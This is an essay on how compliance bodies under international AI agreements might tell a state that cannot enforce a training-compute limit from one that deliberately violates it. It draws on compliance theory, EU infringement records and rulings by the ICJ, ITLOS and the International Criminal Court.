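# Telling Incapacity from Deliberate Violation in International AI Agreements

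## What does it mean to say that a state cannot comply, or will not?

Incapacity means that a state fails to keep an international agreement because it lacks the laws, staff, money, technical means or control of territory it needs to comply. Deliberate violation, also known as defection, means that a state chooses to break the rules, orders someone else to break them, or knowingly protects those who do. Many agreements set up a compliance body, meaning a committee, council or agency with the power to judge whether the parties are keeping their promises. Some of these bodies also make a diagnosis by judging why a violation happened. Governments have decades of experience with such judgements in agreements on climate, the ozone layer, money laundering and weapons, but almost none in artificial intelligence.

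Two invented cases show the difference. Suppose that a treaty forbids anyone to train an AI model above a certain size.

In the *hosted run*, a foreign company owns a data centre in a small state that has joined the treaty. A customer in a third country rents 2,000 of the centre's chips over the internet for thirty days and trains a model above the limit. No ministry in the small state has the staff to notice.

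In the *secret run*, a major power trains a model above the same limit at a state-controlled site and does not declare it. The government has all the engineers and inspectors it needs to enforce the rule.

From abroad, a state that cannot comply may at first look much the same as one that will not. In either case, someone has run a large undeclared computation on the state's territory, and its government has offered no explanation.

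### What an AI agreement would regulate

Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a computation that usually lasts weeks or months and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The processing power for a run, called compute, comes from specialised chips, which large developers use by the thousand. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

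A compute threshold is a limit on that total. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text from If Anyone Builds It, a website that argues against building superintelligent AI, would have governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which is rated at 990 trillion operations per second. If the 2,000 chips in the hosted run are H100s and work at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days, twice the limit. At the draft's 2025 price of around $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the whole cluster would cost a little over $60 million, an investment that a country with no AI regulator could easily attract.

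Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use compute thresholds as a proxy for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss more ideal rules in detail. Compute also has a practical advantage, since chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a threshold without showing that the threshold addresses the risk. A threshold does simplify a compliance body's work in one respect, because a run above the limit breaks the rule whether or not the resulting model ever harms anyone.

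A cloud provider owns or operates chips and sells time on them, often to customers who never visit the country where the chips are. In the hosted run, the owner, the customer and the hardware fall under three different governments. The provider knows how many chips the customer has taken and for how long, but it may not know who is behind the account or what the work is for unless it asks. Know-your-customer rules require it to ask. Even under these rules, a determined customer might avoid detection by splitting up the run. Scher and Thiergart warn that several smaller groups of chips, of perhaps 5,000 each, could carry out a large training run together. If those groups were in different countries, each host government might see only a rental that looked too small to break the limit.

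Companies do most of this work, but the agreement would bind states. Companies would have no direct obligations under it, so each government would have to turn its commitments into domestic rules that companies must obey. Under the draft treaty, each party would therefore agree not to conduct training runs above the limit and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them.

To keep its own laboratories below the limit, a government mainly has to refrain from ordering them to exceed it. To keep everyone else below the limit, it needs a law, an agency to apply that law, people who can interpret a data centre's records, and the power to stop a customer's work. A state may have only some of these. Incapacity is therefore a plausible explanation when a private customer breaks the limit, but a much weaker one when a state laboratory does.

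### Violation, responsibility and cause

A compliance body that learns of either run has to determine whether a violation occurred, whether the state is responsible for it, and why it happened. It can answer one of these questions without knowing the answers to the others.

Whether a run exceeded the limit depends on how many chips it used and for how many hours. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a state's declared uses of compute are what it claims, and checking that it has no undeclared uses. Both invented cases involve undeclared use, which is harder to find because there is no declaration to check.

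Responsibility depends on who acted and on what the state promised. In the secret run, the state itself did the training. In the hosted run, a private customer did, and the state is responsible for failing to prevent it. Whether that failure breaks the agreement can depend on the wording. One article of the draft treaty would require each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders, which reads like a guarantee of the result. The article on training runs uses the softer "not permit", and a government could argue that it cannot permit something it knows nothing about. Negotiators could also write a due diligence obligation, a duty to make proper efforts. A compliance body would then have to consider the small state's staffing before deciding whether the state had broken the agreement at all.

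The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, made a similar distinction in its convention on AI. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, they must "address risks and impacts", and each party declares how it intends to do so.

The cause of a breach depends on what the government knew, what it could have done and what it decided. Technical records can show that 2,000 chips ran for thirty days, but rarely whether a minister had been warned. Budgets, staff lists, internal correspondence and the government's conduct after the discovery are better evidence of that, but inspectors looking for hidden chips might have no reason to collect it.

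Confusing these questions would harm weak states the most. Baker and colleagues observe that if a party refuses to cooperate with verification, others could presume it has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption makes sense for a state hiding a secret training run. But a ministry with no technical staff or records will also fail to answer inspectors' questions, and a compliance body could easily mistake that failure for a refusal.

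Verification research has largely focused on detecting secret training runs. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat an agreement come from well-resourced states, and suggest reading their work as an account of how the United States and China could check on each other. Baker and colleagues aim for methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. It is sensible to start with such states because they are the hardest to catch, but this leaves open how a compliance body should treat a government that hid nothing and did not know about the violation.

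### Four combinations of ability and will

Ability and will vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | **Willing to comply** | **Unwilling to comply** |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to comply** | Compliance, apart from accidents and honest mistakes | Deliberate violation, as in the secret run |
| **Unable to comply** | Incapacity, as in the hosted run | Neither the means nor the wish to enforce the rules |

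Violations can still occur in a state that is able and willing to comply. Its inspectors may miss a well-disguised customer, just as competent tax authorities miss some fraud. A compliance body can infer little about the state's ability or intentions from one such failure, though it would learn more from a long series of them.

A state that is able but unwilling to comply may leave the rules unenforced to attract investment, without running any training itself. This deliberate laxity can produce a private training run that looks exactly like the hosted run from the outside.

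A state that is both unable and unwilling to comply is the easiest case to overlook. The small state might have no inspectors, and its government might be glad of that because the data centre is its largest taxpayer. A visiting team would confirm the staff shortage, but if other countries paid for inspectors, the government might give them nothing to do. A compliance body that looked no further than the shortage would miss the government's unwillingness, which is the more important explanation.

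Real governments also fit these categories imperfectly, partly because "cannot" is seldom meant literally. A poor state could probably hire five engineers if it gave up something else, so a claim of inability usually means that complying would require giving up more than is reasonable. The Council of Europe's convention leaves little room for that argument, because Article 26 requires each party to ensure that its oversight bodies have "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". A party that left its oversight office unstaffed would be in breach even if no company had done anything wrong.

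The parts of a government do not always act together. A finance ministry may refuse a digital ministry's request for inspectors every year. The officials who deal with the compliance body are then sincere when they plead incapacity, although the cabinet has in effect chosen it. In a major power, a military laboratory might begin a run that the leadership never approved, in which case the central government has lost control of part of its own state. If the leaders then learn of the run and protect it, the violation becomes deliberate.

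The diagnosis of the hosted run can change in the same way. At first, the small state does not know about the run and has no means of finding out. Then the compliance body tells the government which data centre and which customer are involved. Asking the provider to suspend one account takes far less expertise than discovering the run did, so the government becomes much more able to act within a single day. If it does nothing for the next three months, pure incapacity is no longer a convincing diagnosis, so any diagnosis needs to specify the date it applies to.

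Some limits on a state's ability to comply are visible before any violation. When Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2025, it declared that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained full control there. The declaration appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention also lets a federal state enter a reservation if its central government has no constitutional power to make its regions legislate. The central government must then inform the regions of the rules and encourage them to act. Such statements deserve more trust than a claim of incapacity first made after an inspector has found a problem, because the state made them when it had no particular violation to explain away.

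### Where international agreements stand in December 2026

No international AI agreement yet has a body that can find that a state has broken a limit on training. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to a binding global instrument, since countries outside Europe may join, but it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It has 21 signatories. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists a ratification by Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October. The list for November, which runs to the 9th, contains no others. Because three months must pass after the fifth ratification, the convention cannot take effect before March 2027.

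Once it does, the parties will report on what they have done and meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can identify problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. The Conference has no stated power to declare a party in violation. The convention would also do little about either of the invented cases. It sets no compute threshold, and its exclusion of most research on systems not yet available for use would probably cover the model in the hosted run. National defence lies outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so a major power could invoke either exception for the secret run.

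The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a political declaration by governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six government signatories and remained open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy from the following day, lists nine. Neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but under the oversight of national authorities. On international machinery, they go no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", in connection with reporting incidents.

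The United States and China have made statements about keeping AI under human control, and the UN Secretary-General has called for a global framework, but neither step has created a compliance body. If the hosted run or the secret run took place today, it would be up to individual governments to judge its cause, each relying on its own intelligence and its own view of the state concerned.

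## Why might the cause of a violation change the right response?

A compliance body could respond to the hosted run and the secret run in the same way, for example by threatening both states with sanctions. Whether that would be a mistake depends on why states break agreements, which scholars of international law and politics have debated since the early 1990s. Some think that most violations result from confusion or weakness, and that other states should respond with discussion and help. Others think that states are tempted to cheat when an agreement demands a lot of them, and that only the prospect of punishment makes them comply.

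### The case for help

Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the classic argument for help in *On Compliance*. They assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties, and admit that nobody can prove it. Anyone who tried to count compliance and violations would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The rival assumption, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to prove.

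Chayes and Chayes prefer their own assumption because it is more useful to people who want to improve compliance, and they also argue that it is plausible. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they usually follow the rule they have. A state need not sign a treaty that conflicts with its interests, and it has a chance to shape the terms during years of negotiation. Officials also generally accept that treaties are binding, as the care they take in drafting them shows.

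If states usually intend to comply, most apparent violations need some other explanation. The rule may be ambiguous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that still counted as the edge.

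Another explanation is limited capacity. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only governments carry out such tests. But to keep a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, a government has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, and it may lack the means to do so. The ban that the secret run breaks is like the nuclear test ban, while the small state's duty in the hosted run is more like the promise on sulphur.

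Chayes and Chayes also have evidence that capacity matters. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Rich states can lack capacity too. Iraq bought supplies for its nuclear weapons programme from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had strong reasons to control such exports and many officials to do so.

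Some treaties require social or economic changes that take years. A state that is behind schedule at one inspection may still be on its way to compliance.

Chayes and Chayes call these explanations "defences", in the legal sense. If the other parties accept one, and the state acted in good faith, then strictly speaking no violation took place. Punishment would then make little sense, and Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who criticise this view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call its supporters the "managerial school". Managerialists recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

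The weak point in Chayes and Chayes's argument is the claim that wilful violations are rare. It rests largely on "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and on case studies, since no count exists. They also discuss a clear exception, a radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing inland. Few people outside the Soviet government thought this was an honest reading of the treaty.

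### The case for punishment

Downs and colleagues agree that states mostly comply and that punishment is rare. But they argue that this doesn't show punishment is unimportant, because states choose which treaties to sign and may choose ones that are easy to follow.

They explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has done harm. She attends concerts in her own district and in a neighbouring one that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, in which case her count doesn't show how well they would play something as difficult as Mahler. This is a selection problem, because the cases available for study are the ones that the players, or the states, already expected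 to manage.

To correct for it, a researcher needs a measure of how difficult each treaty is. Downs and colleagues call this its depth, which they define as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the state's behaviour when it signed, or from the trend before that. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be very deep for a country whose companies already train larger models. For a country with no AI developers, the only demanding part would be policing foreign customers.

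Many well-kept treaties require little of their members. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement of the 1970s, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) gives the example of whaling agreements, whose quotas for many years roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked almost perfect, but evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Some former Soviet states met their pollution limits because their economies had collapsed.

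The compliance record of deeper treaties is worse. Downs and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars. It allowed the United States to convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and both came out at nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. Lack of capacity does not explain why these navies built oversized ships.

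Downs and colleagues use a model of trade to show why deeper agreements should carry harsher punishments. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Both gain from the agreement, but each would temporarily gain more by keeping its own tariffs high while the other lowered its tariffs. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a set number of periods. The threat of two such periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. No cut above 37.19 per cent is stable, even if the punishment would last for ever. The pattern matters more than the exact figures, which depend on assumptions such as a 5 per cent interest rate.

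In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) looked for the same pattern in environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the strength of enforcement provisions. This fits the theory, but governments that care enough about a problem to accept deep cuts may also be more willing to accept penalties, whether or not the penalties improve compliance. Downs does not claim that every agreement needs enforcement provisions. For example, if states agree on how to notify each other of a nuclear accident, none of them gains by breaking the rule.

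Some deep agreements have also had little enforcement, such as the treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor baseline. They may be right, but accepting this reply also means setting aside the best counterexamples to their theory.

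### What each response can change

The argument for punishment comes down to a simple condition. A violation pays when

*G* > *p* × *P*

where *G* is what the state gains by violating, *p* is the chance that others detect it, and *P* is the cost of the penalty to the violator. The penalty can be anything the state would rather avoid, such as a fine, a cancelled loan or exclusion from another agreement. Its size has to match the violator's gain, which may be much larger or smaller than the harm to anyone else. As Downs points out, a state that would save $20 million by ignoring a pollution rule needs a stronger threat than one that would save $2 million.

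Governments can change *p* and *P* together. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. The rules that followed required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector could check in port. A tanker without the right certificate risked detention, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance with the new rules was almost perfect, according to research that Downs and colleagues cite.

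Invented figures can illustrate the condition in the two AI cases. Suppose the secret run is worth $10 billion to the major power, other states have a 25 per cent chance of detecting it, and the penalty would be $5 billion. The expected penalty is $1.25 billion, so the major power still gains from the run. In the small state, suppose some customer has a 30 per cent chance of exceeding the limit each year, the penalty is $10 million, and the government cannot hire inspectors at any price. A foreign team costing $3 million a year would reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

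| | **Penalty ten times larger** | **Free team of inspectors** |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret run** | Expected penalty rises to $12.5 billion, so the run no longer pays | Gain still exceeds the expected penalty by $8.75 billion, so the run goes ahead |
| **Hosted run** | Chance of a violation stays at 30 per cent | Chance of a violation falls to 5 per cent |

The larger penalty would not help in the small state, because nobody there decided to violate the agreement, and paying it would leave the government with less money for inspectors. The major power already has inspectors and has decided not to use them, so the free team would not help there.

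The result changes if the small state could hire the team itself but has other priorities. Suppose foreign governments detect half of all violations on its territory. Hiring the team reduces the chance of a violation by 25 percentage points, so with a $10 million penalty it saves the government an expected $1.25 million a year, less than the team costs. With a $100 million penalty it saves an expected $12.5 million, enough to justify hiring the team. Penalties can therefore lead a state to build capacity it can afford. Giving such a state free inspectors might even be harmful, because the government could learn to wait for help, a problem known as moral hazard.

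Money can also influence a state that gains by violating, if the payment is large and stops when the state cheats, because losing it then works as a penalty. So a compliance body needs to know what a state could do as well as what it wants, and it will often have to act before it is sure of either.

### Tests in the European Union

The European Union has some of the best records for testing these ideas. Its executive, the European Commission, can bring a case against any member state it suspects of breaking EU law. It sends a letter of formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out the legal argument, and finally refers the case to the European Court of Justice. The EU also offers a lot of help, including money for poorer regions, extra time for new members and guidance on unclear rules.

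Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, examined the European Commission's infringement figures for twelve member states from 1978 to 2000. The Commission sent 15,577 formal notices, and 38 per cent of these cases reached a reasoned opinion and 11 per cent reached the European Court of Justice. Tallberg concludes that help and pressure work best together, as steps in a single process. The falling numbers alone cannot prove this, because every member state received both, and some governments may have been about to comply anyway.

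A change in the rules provides better evidence. Until 1993 the Court could not fine a state that ignored its judgments, and the number of ignored judgments kept growing even though the EU was already providing help and clarifying its rules. The Commission first used the new power in 1997, and by the end of 2000 it had proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases. Governments nearly always complied before they had to pay. France settled a case it had lost eleven years earlier, and the Court imposed a fine only once, on Greece, over waste dumping in Crete.

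Tallberg also finds both causes of violation. An EU directive is a law that each member must write into its national law by a deadline. Germany and Spain faced the same directives on air pollution. These followed German practice, so Germany had little to change, while the Spanish authorities refused to act because of the expense. In Finland, by contrast, delays in the Åland Islands, a semi-autonomous region with its own legislative powers, held up the whole country. The Commission opened 290 proceedings against Finland in 1996. After the Finnish government found a way to deal with the problem, the number fell to 44 in 1999.

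To separate such cases, Tallberg proposes counting a violation as a capacity problem only if the central government could not have ensured compliance on its own. If the government says it is "unable" to act because an industry objects, but it still has the power to decide, the violation reflects a preference. The rule is useful because it does not depend on how governments describe themselves. It is harder to apply to staff shortages, which Tallberg treats as a capacity problem even though governments usually decide how many people to employ.

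Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, tested the explanations statistically, using data on more than 6,300 violations to study why some member states break EU law more often than others. Powerful states were the most likely to violate it, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. Efficiency also mattered among powerful states. The United Kingdom, then a member, had about as much political power as Italy but a far more efficient bureaucracy and a much better record. Neither power nor efficiency alone explains the whole pattern.

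*Law and Order in the European Union*, a study of violations from 1978 to 2002, concludes that neither school can explain the differences between countries without also considering how freely governments can act independently of their parliaments. The disagreement with Tallberg is partly about labels, since he counts a slow parliamentary procedure as a form of limited capacity.

All these studies share a weakness in their data. Börzel (2001) warns that no figures measure how much non-compliance actually occurs in the EU. The Commission's statistics cover only the violations it noticed and pursued, and most of its proceedings concern directives that a state was late or careless in writing into national law. An efficient bureaucracy may do well in the statistics partly because it finishes its paperwork on time. National averages are also a poor guide to any single case. Italy's weak bureaucracy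 helps explain its many violations, but a particular Italian violation may still be deliberate.

A state's behaviour after the Commission catches it may be more informative. In Tallberg's figures, Portugal received more formal notices than the United Kingdom despite joining the EU much later, yet only 5 per cent of its cases reached the Court, compared with 20 per cent of Italy's. Börzel (2012) likewise reports that Portugal tends to settle early, while Italy and Belgium wait out the proceedings and sometimes fail to comply even after a second conviction. Portugal's record suggests that its government often fell behind but was willing to catch up. Italy's is harder to interpret, because the delays could come from an inefficient bureaucracy as well as from unwillingness to comply.

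### From EU members to military rivals

The EU's success at ending violations would be hard to repeat in an AI agreement between military rivals. The Commission opened more than 800 cases a year on average, many after complaints from citizens and companies, but a secret run at a state-controlled site would produce few such complaints. Member states hardly ever bring cases against each other because they fear retaliation. Tallberg thinks other agreements are unlikely to reproduce this system, since few governments want to give an outside body so much power.

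The penalties are also too small. The highest daily fine the Commission proposed between 1997 and 2000 comes to about €96 million over a full year. That was enough to sway a European government in a dispute about waste or trade, but it would have little effect on a major power that expected a military advantage worth billions.

Rivals without a common court have to rely on what Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, calls a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it gains more from continuing than from breaking it. The main penalty for breaking it is that the other side stops complying too. This might deter a major power that fears its rival's next model, but it would not deter the small state in the hosted run, which trains no models and has no rival holding back because of it. Damage to a state's reputation can also be a penalty, but it works poorly where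 others cannot easily observe what the state does, as with a hidden data centre.

The finding that capacity matters even in powerful states applies better to AI agreements. It is consistent with the Iraqi case, in which American and West German export controls failed to stop nuclear suppliers from supplying Iraq. If a private company in a major power exceeds a training limit, the country's size and wealth do not prove that its government wanted it to.

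The Krasnoyarsk radar is a closer precedent for the secret run, because it was a deliberate violation by a military rival. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States kept raising the matter, sometimes at the highest level, and linked it to progress on future arms agreements, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes say the United States was patient because the violation did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would build a national missile defence. A secret training run would leave much less room for patience, because it could be over within months and the violating government could copy the finished model to other sites.

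## Does international law excuse a state that was unable to comply?

Chayes and Chayes would accept weakness as a defence from any state that acted in good faith. But under the general rules of international law, a state that breaks a promise because it is weak has usually still broken it. Its weakness matters much more if it promised only to try.

### The general rule

The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the general rules. International courts accept several of the articles as existing law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The definition does not include intent, so a state can commit a wrongful act unintentionally unless the rule it breaks requires intent, as the ban on genocide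 does.

In the case of the secret training run, the compliance body therefore does not have to prove what the leaders were thinking once it has shown that a state laboratory trained a model above the limit.

Force majeure, in Article 23, is the excuse closest to incapacity. It applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event outside the state's control makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. A state cannot rely on it if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. An earthquake that cut all contact with the data centre might qualify. A shortage of inspectors almost certainly would not, because hiring them is expensive rather than impossible. The government also sets its own budget and could see the shortage coming. A state that has lost a province to a rebel army has a better claim, at least for what happens in that province.

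### Promises to try

Capacity matters far more under a due diligence obligation. The leading case arose from Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys in July 1995. Bosnia sued Serbia, which had supported those forces. The International Court of Justice (2007), the UN's main court for disputes between states, held that the duty to prevent genocide is a duty of conduct, meaning that a state must use "all means reasonably available" but does not have to succeed. How much a state must do depends above all on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime.

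Serbia's leaders said they had been powerless. The judges compared this claim with what they knew about Serbia's influence and the information it had. No other party to the Genocide Convention had such strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs, and the European Union's negotiator had personally told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern. Yet Serbia could not show that it had taken any initiative. The Court concluded that Serbia had the means to act and "manifestly refrained from using them".

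The judgment also limits what a weak state can argue. The Court considered it irrelevant whether a state's best efforts would have been enough, since several states acting together might succeed where one would fail. A government can therefore argue that it lacked the means to act, but it cannot excuse its failure to use the means it had by arguing that they would likely have failed. If the small state in the hosted run could have asked the provider about the provider's largest customer, it cannot defend its failure to ask by arguing that the customer would have lied.

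Ignorance is only a partial defence, because the duty to act begins when a state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. The Court applied a much stricter test for complicity, which requires that a state helped the perpetrators while knowing that genocide was under way or about to begin. The judges did not find this proved against Serbia, so they held it responsible for failing to prevent the massacre but not for knowingly assisting it. A compliance body could likewise find that a government had supervised a data centre badly without accusing it of protecting the customer.

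The judges confined their ruling to the Genocide Convention, but the International Court of Justice drew on it in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change to explain why due diligence varies with a state's circumstances. The Court expects a diligent state to have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. It also called a state's capabilities "a key factor" in deciding how much the state must do. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it, its failure to take preventive measures may not count as a lack of diligence.

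The Court limited this concession. The standard depends on each state's actual situation, so a government cannot rely only on being classed as a developing country, and it must do more as its capacity grows. Limited means never justify undue delay or a general exemption. The standard also rises with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, and the Court considered it stringent for climate change. The Court gave no formula for weighing great danger against very limited means, a problem that a dangerous training run in a poor state would create.

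### States of convenience

Lower duties for weak states may attract the companies that most need supervision. Judges had to consider this risk after Nauru, a Pacific island state, asked in 2010 for a legal opinion on deep-sea mining. A company can mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and Nauru was sponsoring one. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) puts Nauru's population at under 10,000 and its GDP at $34 million, little more than half the price of the chips in the hosted run. According to ASIL, Nauru argued that developing countries would effectively have to stay out of the industry if sponsors could not limit their liability.

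In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted a sponsoring state's "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules as a due diligence obligation. The state is therefore not liable for damage caused by the company's violations if it has adopted laws and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance".

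That helped Nauru, but the judges refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries, because the treaty did not provide for one. They also feared that businesses from rich countries would set up companies in poor ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations". They said the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the uniform protection of the sea. They did allow some differences. The duty to take precautions, for example, may be stricter for developed states, and it depends on the knowledge and technical capability of the particular state. They added that developing states should receive help, including training.

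The seabed and climate opinions can be reconciled because every country produces emissions, while sponsoring a mining company is voluntary. A state that cannot supervise a risky business can decline to sponsor it, so it is reasonable to expect more of a state that volunteers.

A state that hosts a data centre is more like a sponsor. The small state did not need 2,000 AI chips on its territory, and refusing permission for a building takes far less expertise than auditing a training run. By the seabed judges' reasoning, its shortage of inspectors is a poor excuse, because it should have found a way to check customers before the centre opened. Lower duties for such hosts would also give anyone planning to exceed the limit a reason to rent chips there.

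The analogy is imperfect because a state that sponsors seabed mining formally vouches for one company. A data centre may have opened under an ordinary building permit before the AI agreement existed, and foreign customers can start or stop using it without asking the government. Negotiators could reduce this difference by requiring governments to license large data centres, so that each host knowingly accepts the responsibility. Even then, equal duties could shut poor states out of a profitable industry, as Nauru feared would happen in seabed mining, unless richer parties paid for some of the supervision.

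### A written test for "unwilling" and "unable"

Under a due diligence obligation, judges take a state's weakness into account without having to make a separate finding about its willingness to comply. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, is unusual because it defines unwillingness and inability separately. When a state is already handling a case, the Court can take it over only if the state is "unwilling or unable" to investigate or prosecute genuinely. Some governments also use this phrase in a different, disputed argument for using force on foreign territory.

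Article 17 of the Rome Statute treats a state as unwilling if it holds proceedings to shield the suspect. A state is also unwilling if its proceedings are unjustifiably delayed, or are not independent or impartial, and this is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. Judges therefore have to infer the state's purpose from its conduct. Inability depends on the state's institutions. A state is unable if its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed, or is unavailable, and the state therefore cannot obtain the accused or the necessary evidence, or otherwise cannot carry out its proceedings.

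In 2013 the same three judges applied these definitions to two Libyans. Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi was the son of Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler overthrown in the 2011 revolution, and Abdullah Al-Senussi had been the ruler's intelligence chief. The Court wanted both men for crimes against humanity during the uprising. Libya wanted to try them itself, so it had to persuade the judges that it could.

| | **Gaddafi, May 2013** | **Al-Senussi, October 2013** |
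|---|---|---|
| **Custody** | A militia in the town of Zintan held him | The government held him in a Tripoli prison |
| **Evidence** | Libya showed only a few items | Libya produced witness statements, written orders, medical records and flight documents |
| **Witness protection** | Libya could not show a working programme | Libya could not show a working programme |
| **Defence lawyer** | He had none, and attempts to find one had failed | He had none, but local lawyers had offered to act |
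| **Finding** | Libya was unable to try him | Libya was neither unable nor unwilling |

In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013), the judges had "no doubt" that Libya's central government was doing all it could to obtain Gaddafi from the militia holding him. But the government had made no concrete progress in the eighteen months since his capture. Its latest plan was to train militia members as judicial police to guard him in Tripoli. Libyan law did not allow a trial in his absence while the authorities knew where in the country he was, so he could not be tried unless the militia transferred him. Prosecutors also could not interview two witnesses, because the government did not control the places where the witnesses were detained.

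Less than five months later, the International Criminal Court (2013) let Libya keep the Al-Senussi case. The country was still dangerous, and the judges still worried about its witnesses, but they held that such difficulties do not make a state unable unless they obstruct the particular case. This case had reached the next stage of Libyan proceedings in September.

Al-Senussi had no defence lawyer, which the judges attributed mainly to the lack of security in Libya, although it could have counted as evidence of bad faith. They found no sign that the government was shielding him or delaying without good reason, but warned that the lack of a lawyer could still become "a fatal obstacle" if nobody solved the problem.

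Appeal judges at the International Criminal Court upheld the Gaddafi decision by a majority in May 2014 and the Al-Senussi decision unanimously that July. The second ruling remained controversial, and according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society*, some of the coalition's members doubted that Libya could give Al-Senussi a fair trial.

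A compliance body could examine the hosted run in similar detail. It would need to know whether the government could enter the data centre, obtain the provider's records and cut off the customer. General facts about the country's poverty would not settle these questions. The judges also tied both decisions to the facts at the time and left room for a later challenge or review. That precaution would be sensible in the hosted run too, because the state's capacity might change quickly.

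Other parts of the Libyan cases are a poor guide to AI agreements. Libya wanted the judges to find it able to prosecute, so it supplied evidence of its strengths, and the judges had to watch for exaggeration. A state accused of breaking an AI agreement would often prefer to look weak. The compliance body would then need evidence of the state's capacity, which the state would have good reason to withhold.

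Either inability or unwillingness was enough for the Court to keep Gaddafi's case, so once the judges had found Libya unable, they did not examine whether it was willing. A compliance body that stopped there might send inspectors to a government that did not intend to use them. The word "collapse" also fits AI supervision less well than it fits courts that once functioned, because many states have never had AI supervision.

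### The drafting choice

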